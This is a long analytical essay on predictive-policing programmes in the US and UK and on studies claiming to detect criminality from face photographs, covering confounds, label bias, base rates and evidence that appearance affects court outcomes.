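In 2017 the department changed the rules to give 5 points for each violent arrest and each gun incident in the past two years, which made contacts less important. After a public hearing in July 2018, it told areas to stop entering new data. In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, announced plans to scrap the list after the audit and criticism from privacy groups (Police Magazine, 2019).

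### Pasco County: repeated visits and a lawsuit

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, repeatedly tracked down the people on its list. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that the office had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. The office gave people points for arrests, even when prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Analysts then used their own judgement to choose whom to target.

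Deputies questioned people and their relatives at home, sometimes late at night, without evidence of a particular crime. They also wrote tickets for overgrown grass and missing house numbers. They went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about five months. A former deputy told the newspaper that the instruction was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

As in Los Angeles, this attention could raise a person's score, because any arrest during a visit added points.

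The office credited its approach with reducing burglary and theft. The newspaper compared Pasco with the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby and found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in those jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This rough comparison does not control for other differences between the areas, but it does not support the claim that the visits worked.

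Four residents sued in 2021 with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The office later told the court that it had ended the programme. In December 2024 it settled, paying $105,000 and admitting that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights.

### Durham's HART model

Durham police in England developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers at Cambridge and used it to decide who could avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation plan. The tool sorted people in custody into three groups by the offences it predicted they would commit within two years. High risk meant a serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime, moderate risk meant only a lesser offence, and low risk meant none. People in the moderate group could join the rehabilitation programme, called Checkpoint.

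*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as a random forest that combined the votes of 509 decision trees. The developers trained it on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. Of its 34 features, 29 concerned the person's history with the police. The rest included age, sex and postcode.

The label came from later arrests in Durham's own records, so it missed arrests in other counties as well as undetected offences. The paper, whose authors included two people who had helped to build or run the model, acknowledged that using postcodes could create a feedback loop.

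HART put about 63% of people in the 2013 custody records in the right group, down from 68.5% in the original data. News reports gave higher figures, with low-risk forecasts right 98% of the time and high-risk ones 88%, but these counted a forecast as wrong only if it missed by two groups. Of the people with a high-risk forecast, about 12% had no new offence on record, only about a third had a serious one, and the rest had lesser offences. This last group should have been forecast as moderate risk, so the error could have kept them out of Checkpoint.

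The developers built in this caution because they considered it worse to miss a dangerous person than to overestimate the risk from a harmless one. This choice is easier to defend when the score is used to decide whether to release someone from custody than when it is used to ration help. Durham later stopped using the tool.

### The UK homicide-prediction project

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study called the Homicide Prediction Project. By then the ministry had renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The study used records on 100,000 to 500,000 people to test whether police and government data could improve predictions of who would kill.

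Statewatch said the data covered people with no convictions, including victims of domestic abuse, and pointed to a data-sharing agreement that listed information on mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that the project was purely for research and used data only on people with at least one conviction. It already scored people on probation for their risk of serious violence, and wanted to know whether extra data would improve those scores. It promised to publish a report.

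Both accounts could be partly right, because a convicted person's file may also record when he was a victim or received treatment. The documents show that officials considered using sensitive health information, but not that police used a homicide score to choose whom to visit.

Label bias should be a smaller problem here than in most crime prediction, because police solve most homicides in Britain. The bigger problem is that so few people kill. As with Chicago's list, even a tool that did much better than chance would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

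### Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol

Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams came to light in September 2026. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, identified one in Spokane, Washington, and another in Laredo, Texas. His main evidence is a government document from the criminal case of Kyle Olson, whom a Montana state trooper stopped in May.

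The trooper told Olson that his licence plate was partly obscured. In the document, a Border Patrol agent wrote that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and had passed this on to local police (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Federal Agents Are Secretly Monitoring Americans' Financial Transactions*). Olson, who worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California, had marijuana products in the car. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing drugs to sell. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) found no report of how the case ended.

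It is unclear whether the teams use a score, or even a statistical model. Agents may just look through bank records for things they consider suspicious. The Border Patrol declined to discuss its methods or data, citing security, and said that it follows the law and privacy rules. It has also refused to say how it got the financial records, according to *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

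A related Border Patrol programme uses licence-plate cameras and an algorithm that flags unusual journeys. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a delivery driver in Texas whom police stopped for going 5 mph over the limit, after a tip from the Border Patrol. The police found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, but a model like Chicago's would still have counted the arrest.

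No outcome data are public for either programme. A former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which travel patterns to look for, while a former official elsewhere knew of no successes based on plate patterns alone. A Texas sheriff's deputy who searched another driver's car and found nothing said this happened "nine times out of 10". An outside evaluator would need the number of tips, stops, searches and finds, and the rate at which ordinary traffic stops on the same roads turn up contraband. Olson's case became public because police found something and charged him. Most drivers who were let go would have no court file to reveal the tip.

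### Could scores direct help instead of enforcement?

Serious violence is concentrated among a small number of people, and some of them are easy to identify. In the Chicago data, people with at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim made up well under 1% of residents but about 17% of the next year's homicide victims. A city that can fund a few thousand places in a jobs or counselling programme could reasonably start with these people.

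About one in 270 of those people died in a homicide that year, so nearly everyone on such a list would be a false alarm. Saunders and colleagues point out that this matters little if the response is cheap and harmless, but a great deal if it is intrusive. An unnecessary offer of counselling wastes some money, whereas repeated unnecessary police stops can seriously disrupt someone's life and may leave him with an arrest record. This is the best argument for a list, but it supports only lists that police do not use for enforcement.

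Chicago seldom used its list that way. In the pilot, only one of the 22 districts offered services. Its commander and a charity worker made the offers in person, reaching fewer than 5% of the people on the list, and nobody tracked whether anyone accepted them. The later warning programme combined offers of support with the threat of harsher charges. The county sheriff also used the scores for a voluntary jail programme that taught conflict resolution and anger management, but the city's review gives no results for it.

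Saunders and colleagues cite encouraging research on programmes that pair warnings with help for small groups of violent offenders. But police and community members chose those groups themselves, so the results are little evidence of what an algorithm would add.

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a better test, a randomised trial of READI Chicago with 2,456 men. The programme offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm referred some of the men, and outreach workers or staff in jails and parole offices referred the others. The men referred were in real danger, with 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months. Just over half of those offered the programme started it.

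The trial found no significant change in its main measure, a combined index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Men referred by outreach workers did much better, with 79% fewer such arrests and 43% fewer victimisations. Within that group, the benefit was concentrated among men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk. A score may therefore be most useful to outreach workers who already know the men and must decide whom to offer a place first.

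## What the criminal-face experiments measured

The scores in Chicago, Los Angeles and Durham came from what police had recorded about each person. To train a face classifier, researchers need photographs of people labelled as criminals. In the best-known experiments, they got those photographs from the police and photographs of everyone else from other sources.

### Wu and Zhang's photographs

Wu and Zhang, in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, reported in November 2016 that a computer could tell criminals from other men by their faces. They used 1,856 ID-style photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 who had no facial hair, scars or other markings:

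| Label | Photographs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-criminal | 1,126 | Websites, searched by a program |
| Criminal | 330 | Wanted notices from national and provincial police |
| Criminal | 400 | A city police department, under a confidentiality agreement |

The men in the web photographs ranged from waiters and lorry drivers to doctors and professors, and about half had university degrees. The paper describes the men in the police photographs as convicted criminals, although 330 of them were wanted suspects. It also counts 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 rather than 730. Some men may have been counted twice, but the paper does not explain the difference. The error would not have affected the results, because the classifiers did not use the type of crime.

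Wu and Zhang took some sensible precautions. They cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the background and shrank the result to 80 by 80 pixels. They also converted the pictures to greyscale and gave them all the same overall mix of light and dark.

### Four classifiers and three measurements

Three of the four classifiers used numerical descriptions of each face, such as the positions of the eye corners, mouth corners and nose tip. The fourth was a convolutional neural network, a program that learns which patterns to use directly from the pixels. The researchers divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until they had tested every part. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

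| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.954 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.884 |
| Logistic regression | 0.867 |

The neural network classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly. A program that called every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time, so the network had found some difference between the groups. Wu and Zhang concluded that inferring criminality from faces was valid.

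They also looked for features that differed between the groups and picked out three. These are the averages, after they had rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1:

| Measurement | Police photographs | Web photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.581 | 0.486 | 20% higher |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.389 | 0.412 | 6% lower |
| Angle between lines from the nose tip to the mouth corners | 0.296 | 0.386 | 23% lower |

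The paper's text swaps the lip and angle percentages, so the figures above are based on its table of averages. Because of the rescaling, a 23% difference does not necessarily mean that the real angle was 23% smaller.

The groups overlapped a great deal on all three measurements. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the spreads in the paper imply that a random man from the police photographs would have a smaller nose-mouth angle than a random man from the web photographs about 70% of the time. For the distance between the eyes, the figure would be about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

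### Smiles and publicity photographs

The photographs labelled "criminal" all came from the police, and those labelled "non-criminal" from the web. This is a confound, an incidental difference between two groups that a model can use instead of the difference it is supposed to learn. Anything that distinguishes police photographs from web photographs would have helped the classifiers tell the two groups apart, even if it had nothing to do with crime.

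In *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for the university course Calling Bullshit, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that the difference might be how flattering the photographs were. People usually choose a flattering portrait for a company website because they want to make a good impression, but few get to choose a flattering photograph for an identity card.

A smile widens the nose-mouth angle by pulling the corners of the mouth apart, and it straightens the upper lip. The web photographs had wider angles and straighter upper lips than the police photographs. Bergstrom and West therefore argued that the classifiers were detecting facial expressions rather than the fixed structure of the face.

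Bergstrom and West had only six of the original photographs to look at, three from each group. The men labelled as criminals were frowning or scowling, and the others were faintly smiling. Bergstrom and West saw the same pattern in the paper's composite faces, which average many photographs. Wu and Zhang had written that the average faces of the two groups looked almost the same.

The smile argument explains the two mouth measurements very well, but not the distance between the eyes. The average for that distance differs by only 6% between the two groups, though a measure that compares the full distributions shows a difference about as large as the one for lip curvature. How far the camera is from a face can alter the face's apparent proportions, so this difference could also be an effect of how the photographs were taken. Nobody outside the project can check, because the researchers did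 not publish the full set of photographs.

The choice of photograph can affect how accurately people judge strangers from their faces. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which people guessed strangers' social class. They were right about 57% of the time with pictures from dating websites, but only 51.5% of the time with pictures taken under standardised conditions. Most of the little they could detect seems to have come from how the strangers presented themselves.

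### The researchers' replies

Wu and Zhang answered their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which they added to a revised version of the paper in May 2017. Some critics had noticed that men in the web photographs wore white-collared shirts. The researchers replied that the classifiers had seen only the cropped faces, and that the paper showed full portraits only as illustrations. This is a good answer to the objection about collars, but the classifiers could still use facial expressions, such as smiles, in the cropped images.

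The researchers said they had controlled for obvious smiles and sadness but not for subtler differences in expression, such as whether a face was relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite faces and noticed only that the non-criminal ones looked somewhat more relaxed. The researchers suggested that Western and Chinese viewers might read the same faces differently.

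That is possible, but it does not support their conclusion. Relaxation is also a temporary state of the facial muscles, and a man may well be more relaxed when posing for his employer's website than for an official document. Wu and Zhang confirmed that the police images were government ID portraits and that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the other photographs for their websites.

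They also apologised for not controlling for social class, because they couldn't get the necessary data. They expected the classifiers to do worse with that control. Half the men in the web photographs had degrees, so a classifier could have picked up signs of class in their skin, weight or grooming.

In the revised paper, the researchers took two new precautions to deal with differences between cameras. They used software to remove traces of image compression, and they tested the classifiers on pictures with added random noise, which should mask any faint pattern left by a particular camera. At the highest noise level, the neural network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. That drop is hard to interpret because noise hides facial detail as well as camera traces.

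The classifiers that used only the positions of facial landmarks lost less accuracy as noise increased. Their accuracy was between 79% and 84% without noise and between 77% and 79% with the most noise. This is decent evidence that camera traces do not fully explain the results. But a smile moves the corners of the mouth, so a classifier could detect one from landmark positions.

In another check, the researchers took four casual photographs of each of ten male students, and the classifiers gave consistent results more than 83% of the time. The paper does not include the number of students the classifiers labelled as criminals, which would have been more informative.

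Wu and Zhang objected most strongly to the suggestion that they had set out to identify criminals. They said their only motive was to learn whether a machine could form the same first impressions of a face as people do. For that purpose, the labels should have been people's opinions of each face, but the classifiers learned to predict whether the police had supplied the photograph. The project did collect fifty Chinese students' opinions of seven composite faces, and according to the paper their intuitions agreed with the labels. That agreement also fits the smile argument, because people tend to trust a friendly or relaxed face more than a tense one.

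### Why random relabelling misses a confound

The researchers' main defence was to relabel every photograph "criminal" or "non-criminal" at random and run all the experiments again. Average accuracy was 48%, no better than chance. They reasoned that if the original result had come from overfitting, which means memorising quirks of the training photographs, the classifiers would also have separated the randomly labelled groups.

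Overfitting was already an unlikely explanation, because the classifier was scored only on photographs it had not seen in training. A network that had memorised random labels would do very well on its training photographs but get only about half the new ones right. The relabelling test adds some reassurance that no test photographs had slipped into the training data. These checks are good evidence against overfitting, though Bergstrom and West did not think overfitting was the problem.

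But the test cannot detect a confound. Suppose every police photograph had a faint tint and no web photograph did. A classifier that looked only at the tint would match the real labels perfectly. If researchers then assigned the labels by coin toss, about half of the tinted photographs and half of the untinted ones would be labelled "criminal". The tint would no longer predict the label, so accuracy would fall to 50%, just as it would for a classifier that could recognise criminals.

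*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) explains that ordinary shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as their link to everything else. Wu and Zhang went further than their test justified when they concluded that the drop in accuracy "can only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two groups. The test showed that the two groups of photographs were separable, but it did not show what separated them.

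A better method is to shuffle labels only among photographs that share the same value of the suspected confound. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) proposed this for medical data. If sex is the suspected confound, for example, researchers shuffle the women's labels among the women and the men's among the men. This preserves the labels' link with sex but removes any other direct link with the data.

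Suppose researchers have 100 police photographs of faces, 80 of which show criminals, and 100 web photographs, 20 of which show criminals. They shuffle the criminal and non-criminal labels within each source, then retrain and retest the classifier.

| What the classifier can detect | Accuracy with real labels | Accuracy after shuffling within each source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the source of the photograph | 80% | 80% |
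| Only criminality, perfectly | 100% | 68% |

The classifier that detects only the source is just as accurate after the shuffle, so the test identifies it. The other classifier loses much of its accuracy but stays above 50%, because most of the criminals are in the police photographs and most of the "criminal" labels are still on those photographs after the shuffle. So a score above 50% after shuffling does not prove that a classifier relied on the source. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) warns against using such scores to estimate how much a confound contributed.

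Researchers could not run this test on Wu and Zhang's photographs. Every police photograph is labeled "criminal" and every web photograph "non-criminal", so shuffling labels within either group changes nothing. The test would require some police-held ID photographs of men without a record and some website portraits of men with one.

### Mugshots against research photographs

A later study, since withdrawn by its authors, reported an even higher accuracy of 97%. The researchers trained a neural network on 5,000 mugshots of people arrested in the United States and 5,000 faces from five other collections, which they treated as non-criminal. All the pictures were frontal views with neutral expressions, cropped to the face and in greyscale, at 128 by 128 pixels. Because the expressions were neutral, smiling is less likely to explain this result than the Chinese study's.

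Other differences remained. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, found several that matched the labels exactly:

| | Mugshots | Other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One government collection | Five other collections |
| What the camera photographed | A printed photograph | A living person |
| Camera | One model for all the prints | Various |
| Original file format | PNG, which keeps every detail | JPEG, which discards some |
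| Original colour | Greyscale | Colour, which the researchers converted to greyscale |

Any of these could leave traces that a neural network can detect but a person cannot. Forensic analysts can often use neural networks to identify the camera that took a picture from its noise pattern.

The authors had acknowledged that the mugshots came from a different source and differed in camera, lighting, distance and resolution. They thought this might have "slightly contributed" to the result, but they never measured the contribution, so they had no basis for "slightly". They did check whether the classifier had relied on sex, since 96% of the mugshots and 75% of the other faces were of men. Accuracy was almost the same with men only, so sex was not the explanation, but this check did not remove any of the differences listed in the table.

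Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew the article in *Retraction Note* because they had not sought ethics committee approval before using people's biometric data. The note does not mention the confound, so the retraction is not evidence that the result was wrong, though the study's design gives plenty of reason to think it was.

### A classifier that labelled most ordinary faces as criminal

Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily a program can get such a result. They labelled 1,721 mugshots from the same government collection "criminal" and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used set of photographs from the web, "non-criminal". They used a simple method to record the direction of the edges in each small patch of a picture, then separated the two groups with a support vector machine rather than a neural network.

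The program was trained on 60% of the pictures and correctly classified 95.86% of the rest, close to the 97% accuracy in the withdrawn study.

Next they ran the same program on 689 faces from FERET, another standard research collection. They expected that few or none of these people had been convicted of a crime. The program labelled 63% of the faces as criminal.

This second step matters most, because the first test alone could not rule out that the program had learned to recognise criminals. If it had, it should have labelled hardly anyone in FERET as one. It more likely labelled people there as criminals because FERET's posed portraits look more like mugshots than like pictures from the web. The experiment does not prove that the earlier neural networks used the same cues, but neither of those studies made the easy check of trying its classifier on a new collection of ordinary people.

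Similar mistakes have misled researchers in other fields. One dataset for detecting whether two people are related paired each parent with a child cropped from the same photograph. Other researchers found that a program comparing only the colours of the two images did better than several published methods.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals and conferences reject any paper that uses machine learning to predict labels for images when the images for each label come entirely from a different source. This rule is easy to apply and would have stopped both criminal-face studies. It is only a minimum, because a researcher could technically comply by adding one police photograph of a man with no record, and the classifier could still get nearly every answer right by recognising the source.

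They also describe more convincing designs. Researchers could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same team photograph. An independent group would keep the test pictures secret so researchers could not keep adjusting a program until it happened to do well on them.

Wu and Zhang pointed out that their sample was about ten times as large as that of an earlier Cornell University study, in which people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. But that study also mixed sources, using mugshots of arrested people and campus photographs of students. According to Bowyer and colleagues, a later Cornell study took all its photographs from one source, and people's accuracy was low, though still above chance. This small remaining effect is much less impressive than 90% accuracy and could have many causes.

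### High accuracy without any criminals

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, accept that such an accurate classifier has found a real pattern, as defenders of this research might argue. They object that researchers decide what the pattern means without ruling out other explanations.

One of their examples is a program that sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5% accuracy. Its makers collected the pictures from the web and did not explain how they chose the labels. Andrews and colleagues think the makers probably typed the category names into a search engine. A search for convicted criminals returns mostly mugshots. In the sample pictures the makers published, everyone labelled autistic appeared to have a chromosomal disorder such as Down's syndrome, so the program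 may have learned to recognise that disorder instead of autism.

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) trained a classifier that reached high accuracy without any pictures of real criminals. They started with computer-generated faces of people who do not exist and used image-editing models to make each person look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. The classifier was trained to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

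With an OpenAI model, the classifier was right about 97% of the time. The researchers then looked at the pictures and found that the model had added mugshot backgrounds and police placards to the "criminal" ones. When they told it not to, accuracy fell to 86%. With a Google model, accuracy fell from 83% to 77%. With Qwen, a model anyone can download, accuracy was only 54% before the instruction.

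The 86% and 77% reflect what the image models had learned to associate with a criminal record. They cannot reflect any link between faces and crime, because nobody in the pictures had committed a crime. Datta and colleagues noticed the placards because they inspected the pictures, but they could not have seen a difference in file compression or camera noise that way.

### How many flagged men would be criminals?

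Some news coverage of Wu and Zhang's paper treated the neural network's accuracy as the chance that a man it flagged was a criminal. In their reply, Wu and Zhang explained why this is wrong. The chance also depends on the base rate of criminals among men:

P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

Here 0.89 is the share of criminals the classifier flags, 0.07 is the share of other men it flags, and 0.0036 is the base rate. In a city with 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals. The classifier would flag about 320 of them and about 6,975 of the other 99,640, so roughly 22 of every 23 flagged men would not be criminals.

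The arithmetic is right, but the 89% figure may be wrong. If the classifier had flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the others, its overall accuracy on the 1,856 photographs would have been 91%, not 89.5%. Wu and Zhang may have used the overall accuracy by mistake. With a 7% false-positive rate, an accuracy of 89.5% implies that the classifier flagged about 84% of the criminals. Using 84% instead would lower the answer only slightly, to 4.2%.

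The base rate matters more. Wu and Zhang call 0.36% "the crime rate of China" and give no source for it. A crime rate usually counts the offences recorded in one year and divides them by the whole population, including women and children. Their classifier was supposed to identify adult men who had ever been convicted. That share is probably higher, because convictions build up over a lifetime and most offenders are men. On the other hand, one man can commit many offences, and many offences never lead to a conviction. This is how the answer changes with the base rate:

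| Share of men who are criminals | Chance that a flagged man is one |
|---|---|
| 0.36% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 7.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 59% |

The 4.4% depends heavily on a number that Wu and Zhang did not justify and that measures something else. They also described the result as the chance that a flagged man will break the law. The photographs contain no information about that, since their labels concerned the past. A forecast would need a base rate for future offending over a stated period, and error rates from a test in which researchers photographed men and then tracked whether they broke the law.

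Wu and Zhang meant the calculation to reassure people, and they said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method. But the calculation assumes that the classifier would flag 89% of criminals and 7% of other men in the street, and those rates come from comparing police photographs with web photographs. If the classifier recognised only the type of photograph, it would flag criminals and other men at the same rate in pictures from a single street camera. A flagged man would then be no more likely to be a criminal than anyone else, a chance of 0.36% at Wu and Zhang's base rate.

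## Why better photographs would not solve the labelling problem

If one office photographed everyone with the same camera, under the same lights and against the same wall, and researchers then looked up who had a conviction, a classifier trained on the pictures could not rely on where each photograph came from. But it could still pick out convicted people better than chance, even if faces had no connection with conduct, because police, judges and jurors also see faces and may treat people differently because of them.

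### How a face could predict conviction but not crime

In a hypothetical population, people in Group A and Group B have different kinds of face. The same share of each group offends, but courts convict a larger share of the offenders in Group B, perhaps because witnesses and jurors find their faces more suspicious.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
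| Share of offenders whom courts convict | 20% | 30% |
| People with a conviction | 20 | 30 |
| Conviction rate | 2% | 3% |

A classifier that can tell the two kinds of face apart will give everyone in Group B the higher score. Its AUC is 0.55 for predicting conviction and 0.50, the same as guessing, for predicting offending. On a test with equal numbers of convicted and unconvicted people, it would be right about 55% of the time. The face has the same role here as the heavily policed district had in models trained on arrests.

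An effect of this size is too small to explain accuracy of 90% or more. The mixed sources of the photographs explain that much better. But the effect could easily explain a modest result from a carefully controlled study.

### Mugshots from one county

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan took all their photographs from one source, the sheriff's website in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where mugshots show each defendant from the front against a grey background. They trained a neural network to predict from the mugshot alone whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. Their data covered 51,751 arrests from 2017 to 2020, and nobody appeared in both the training and the test data.

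The network had an AUC of 0.625 on new defendants. A model that also used the charge, prior record, age and sex had an AUC of 0.780, so the face alone gave 45% of that model's improvement over guessing (0.125 out of 0.280). Judges jailed 23% of defendants. The jailing rate was 20 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest face scores than for the quarter with the lowest. It differed by only about 5 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

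Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the network predicts judges' decisions rather than defendants' behaviour. Known influences such as sex, age, skin tone and how trustworthy a face looks explained only about 22% of the variation in its scores. To find out what else it was using, the researchers altered faces to raise or lower the score and asked people to describe the difference. Many mentioned grooming, and in a second round many mentioned how wide or heavy the face was. Judges were more likely to release real defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered faces at random, and people playing the role of judge showed the same preferences.

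The face scores also predicted rearrest. Among released defendants, a score 10 percentage points higher went with a rearrest rate about 6 points higher. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that the difference should have been about 11 points if judges were using faces only as a guide to the risk of rearrest, and they tentatively concluded that judges were making mistakes. They do not present the 6-point difference as proof that faces reveal criminality, because police decide whom to arrest and may react to faces as judges do. These data cannot show how much of the difference comes from the defendants' conduct.

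The study concerns pretrial detention, not conviction, but research that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite found that such detention affects the chance of a guilty plea. A judge's reaction to a face can therefore influence who is later convicted.

### Does appearance affect verdicts?

Comparing real verdicts is difficult because researchers seldom know who was guilty. In mock cases, they can keep the evidence the same and change the face.

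In *Can we reduce facial biases?*, Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020) gave 325 American adults ten invented small-claims disputes, each with photographs of the plaintiff and the defendant. Everyone pictured was a White man, and the researchers had edited the photographs to make each man look more or less trustworthy. Participants ruled against untrustworthy-looking defendants 57% of the time and against trustworthy-looking ones 49% of the time. Each dispute paired a trustworthy-looking man with an untrustworthy-looking one, so this gap combines the effects of both faces.

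The researchers then tried to reduce the bias. Teaching participants that facial impressions are unreliable slightly weakened their belief in them but did not significantly change their verdicts. In another experiment, participants gave a verdict before they saw the photographs and could revise it afterwards. Most kept their verdict, but those who changed it usually followed the stereotype, and the overall bias increased.

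These were civil disputes with little evidence on either side, so a small influence could easily change the result. An experiment with criminal charges found that attractiveness had no significant effect on ratings of guilt. In *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime*, Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) showed 83 people silent five-second clips of 60 men speaking in court. Each clip came with a short description of a robbery, a sexual assault or a violent attack, and the participants rated how likely the man was to be guilty.

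The two results are compatible because one experiment varied trustworthiness and the other varied attractiveness. Kramer and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments on attractiveness and guilt as mixed. They also cite a study of real outcomes in which police were less likely to arrest women who were more attractive, and courts were less likely to convict them. Appearance plausibly sways some close verdicts, but there is little evidence on how often this happens in criminal courts.

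### Does appearance affect sentences?

The best-known studies of real courts concern the death penalty. They can show whether people in a courtroom respond to a defendant's face when the stakes are very high. Juries had already convicted every defendant studied, so these studies cannot show that appearance affects who gets the label "criminal".

Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues (2006), in *Looking Deathworthy*, used Philadelphia murder cases from 1979 to 1999. In 44 of them, a jury had convicted a Black man of killing a White victim. Students who did not know who the men were rated how stereotypically Black each one looked. The researchers then compared the men in the upper and lower halves of the ratings, adjusting for six other influences, including the severity of the murder and the defendant's attractiveness:

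| Victim | Death sentences, less stereotypical half | Death sentences, more stereotypical half |
|---|---|---|
| White (44 defendants) | 24.4% | 57.5% |
| Black (118 defendants) | 46.6% | 45% |

The gap in the cases with White victims is very large, but it amounts to only about seven death sentences and was barely statistically significant. The difference between the two rows was also significant. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that jurors think more about race when the killer and the victim are of different races, which would fit the pattern, but they did not test this.

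Evidence on trustworthy faces is more disputed. In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2015) had people rate how trustworthy 742 convicted murderers in Florida looked in photographs. Inmates who looked less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death rather than life in prison. The link also appeared among people who were sentenced and later exonerated. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*, Wilson and Rule argued that this points to bias rather than to worse criminals having less trustworthy faces.

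In a follow-up, Wilson and Rule found the same link with a new set of convicted murderers. But *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing* (Kramer and Gardner, 2019) reports three attempts to repeat the original finding: with the original photographs, with several photographs of each person, and with a larger group of people. Each attempt found little support for it, and ratings depended significantly on which photograph was used.

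That last result is a problem for all such studies, because jurors see a defendant in person, often for days, and one photograph may be a poor guide to how he looked to them. Kramer and Gardner concluded that facial trustworthiness has no influence on sentences in serious cases. That conclusion goes too far, since failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, but the Florida result now looks much less secure.

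Sentence length can also affect a face classifier if its "criminal" photographs come from current prisoners. Eberhardt and colleagues cite research in which defendants with the most stereotypically Black features served up to eight months longer than those with the least, after adjustment for criminal history. Suppose courts send 100 people a year to prison from each of two groups, and one group serves 24 months and the other 32. On any given day, the prison will hold 200 people from the first group and about 267 from the second. The second group will make up 57% of the photographs, even though the courts imprison equal numbers from each.

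### Five photographs of one person

Bowyer and colleagues think that no experiment could rescue the idea of detecting criminals from faces, because there is no sensible way to decide which photographs to label "criminal". They imagine five photographs of the same person:

| Photograph | When the camera took it |
|---|---|
| A | Before the person had ever thought of committing a crime |
| B | After deciding to commit one |
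| C | After committing it, but before anyone found out |
| D | In prison, after conviction |
| E | After release |

A developer who labels all five photographs "criminal" must believe that some people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. If the label starts at B, the developer must believe that deciding to commit a crime changed the person's face. If it starts at C, the crime itself must have changed the face, and if it starts at D, the conviction must have. The developer also has to say whether release changes the face back. Bowyer and colleagues find none of these answers believable.

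They make a similar argument about the law. A person who uses marijuana may be breaking US federal law but not the law of their state, and a state can change its law while people's faces stay the same. US states made rape within marriage a crime between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, so whether a man who raped his wife counted as a criminal depended on where and when he did it.

These arguments work well against the idea of a fixed criminal type and against any program meant to label every face correctly, but they do not rule out a weak statistical correlation. A developer could define the label as "has a conviction by the age of 60" and apply it to all five photographs. The label would be a fact about the person's record, and using it would not require believing in born criminals.

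Some correlation between facial appearance and convictions almost certainly exists, because men have more convictions than women and most faces reveal a person's sex. If 6% of men and 2% of women had a conviction, a program that labelled every man "criminal" and every woman "non-criminal" would be right about 63% of the time on a test with equal numbers of convicted and unconvicted people.

There could also be weaker links among men of the same age. Fights and heavy drinking can leave marks on a face and may also lead to arrests. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that fetal alcohol disorders can affect both appearance and behaviour, though most offenders do not have one. Jaeger and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness correctly about 55% of the time, and others in which they did no better than chance.

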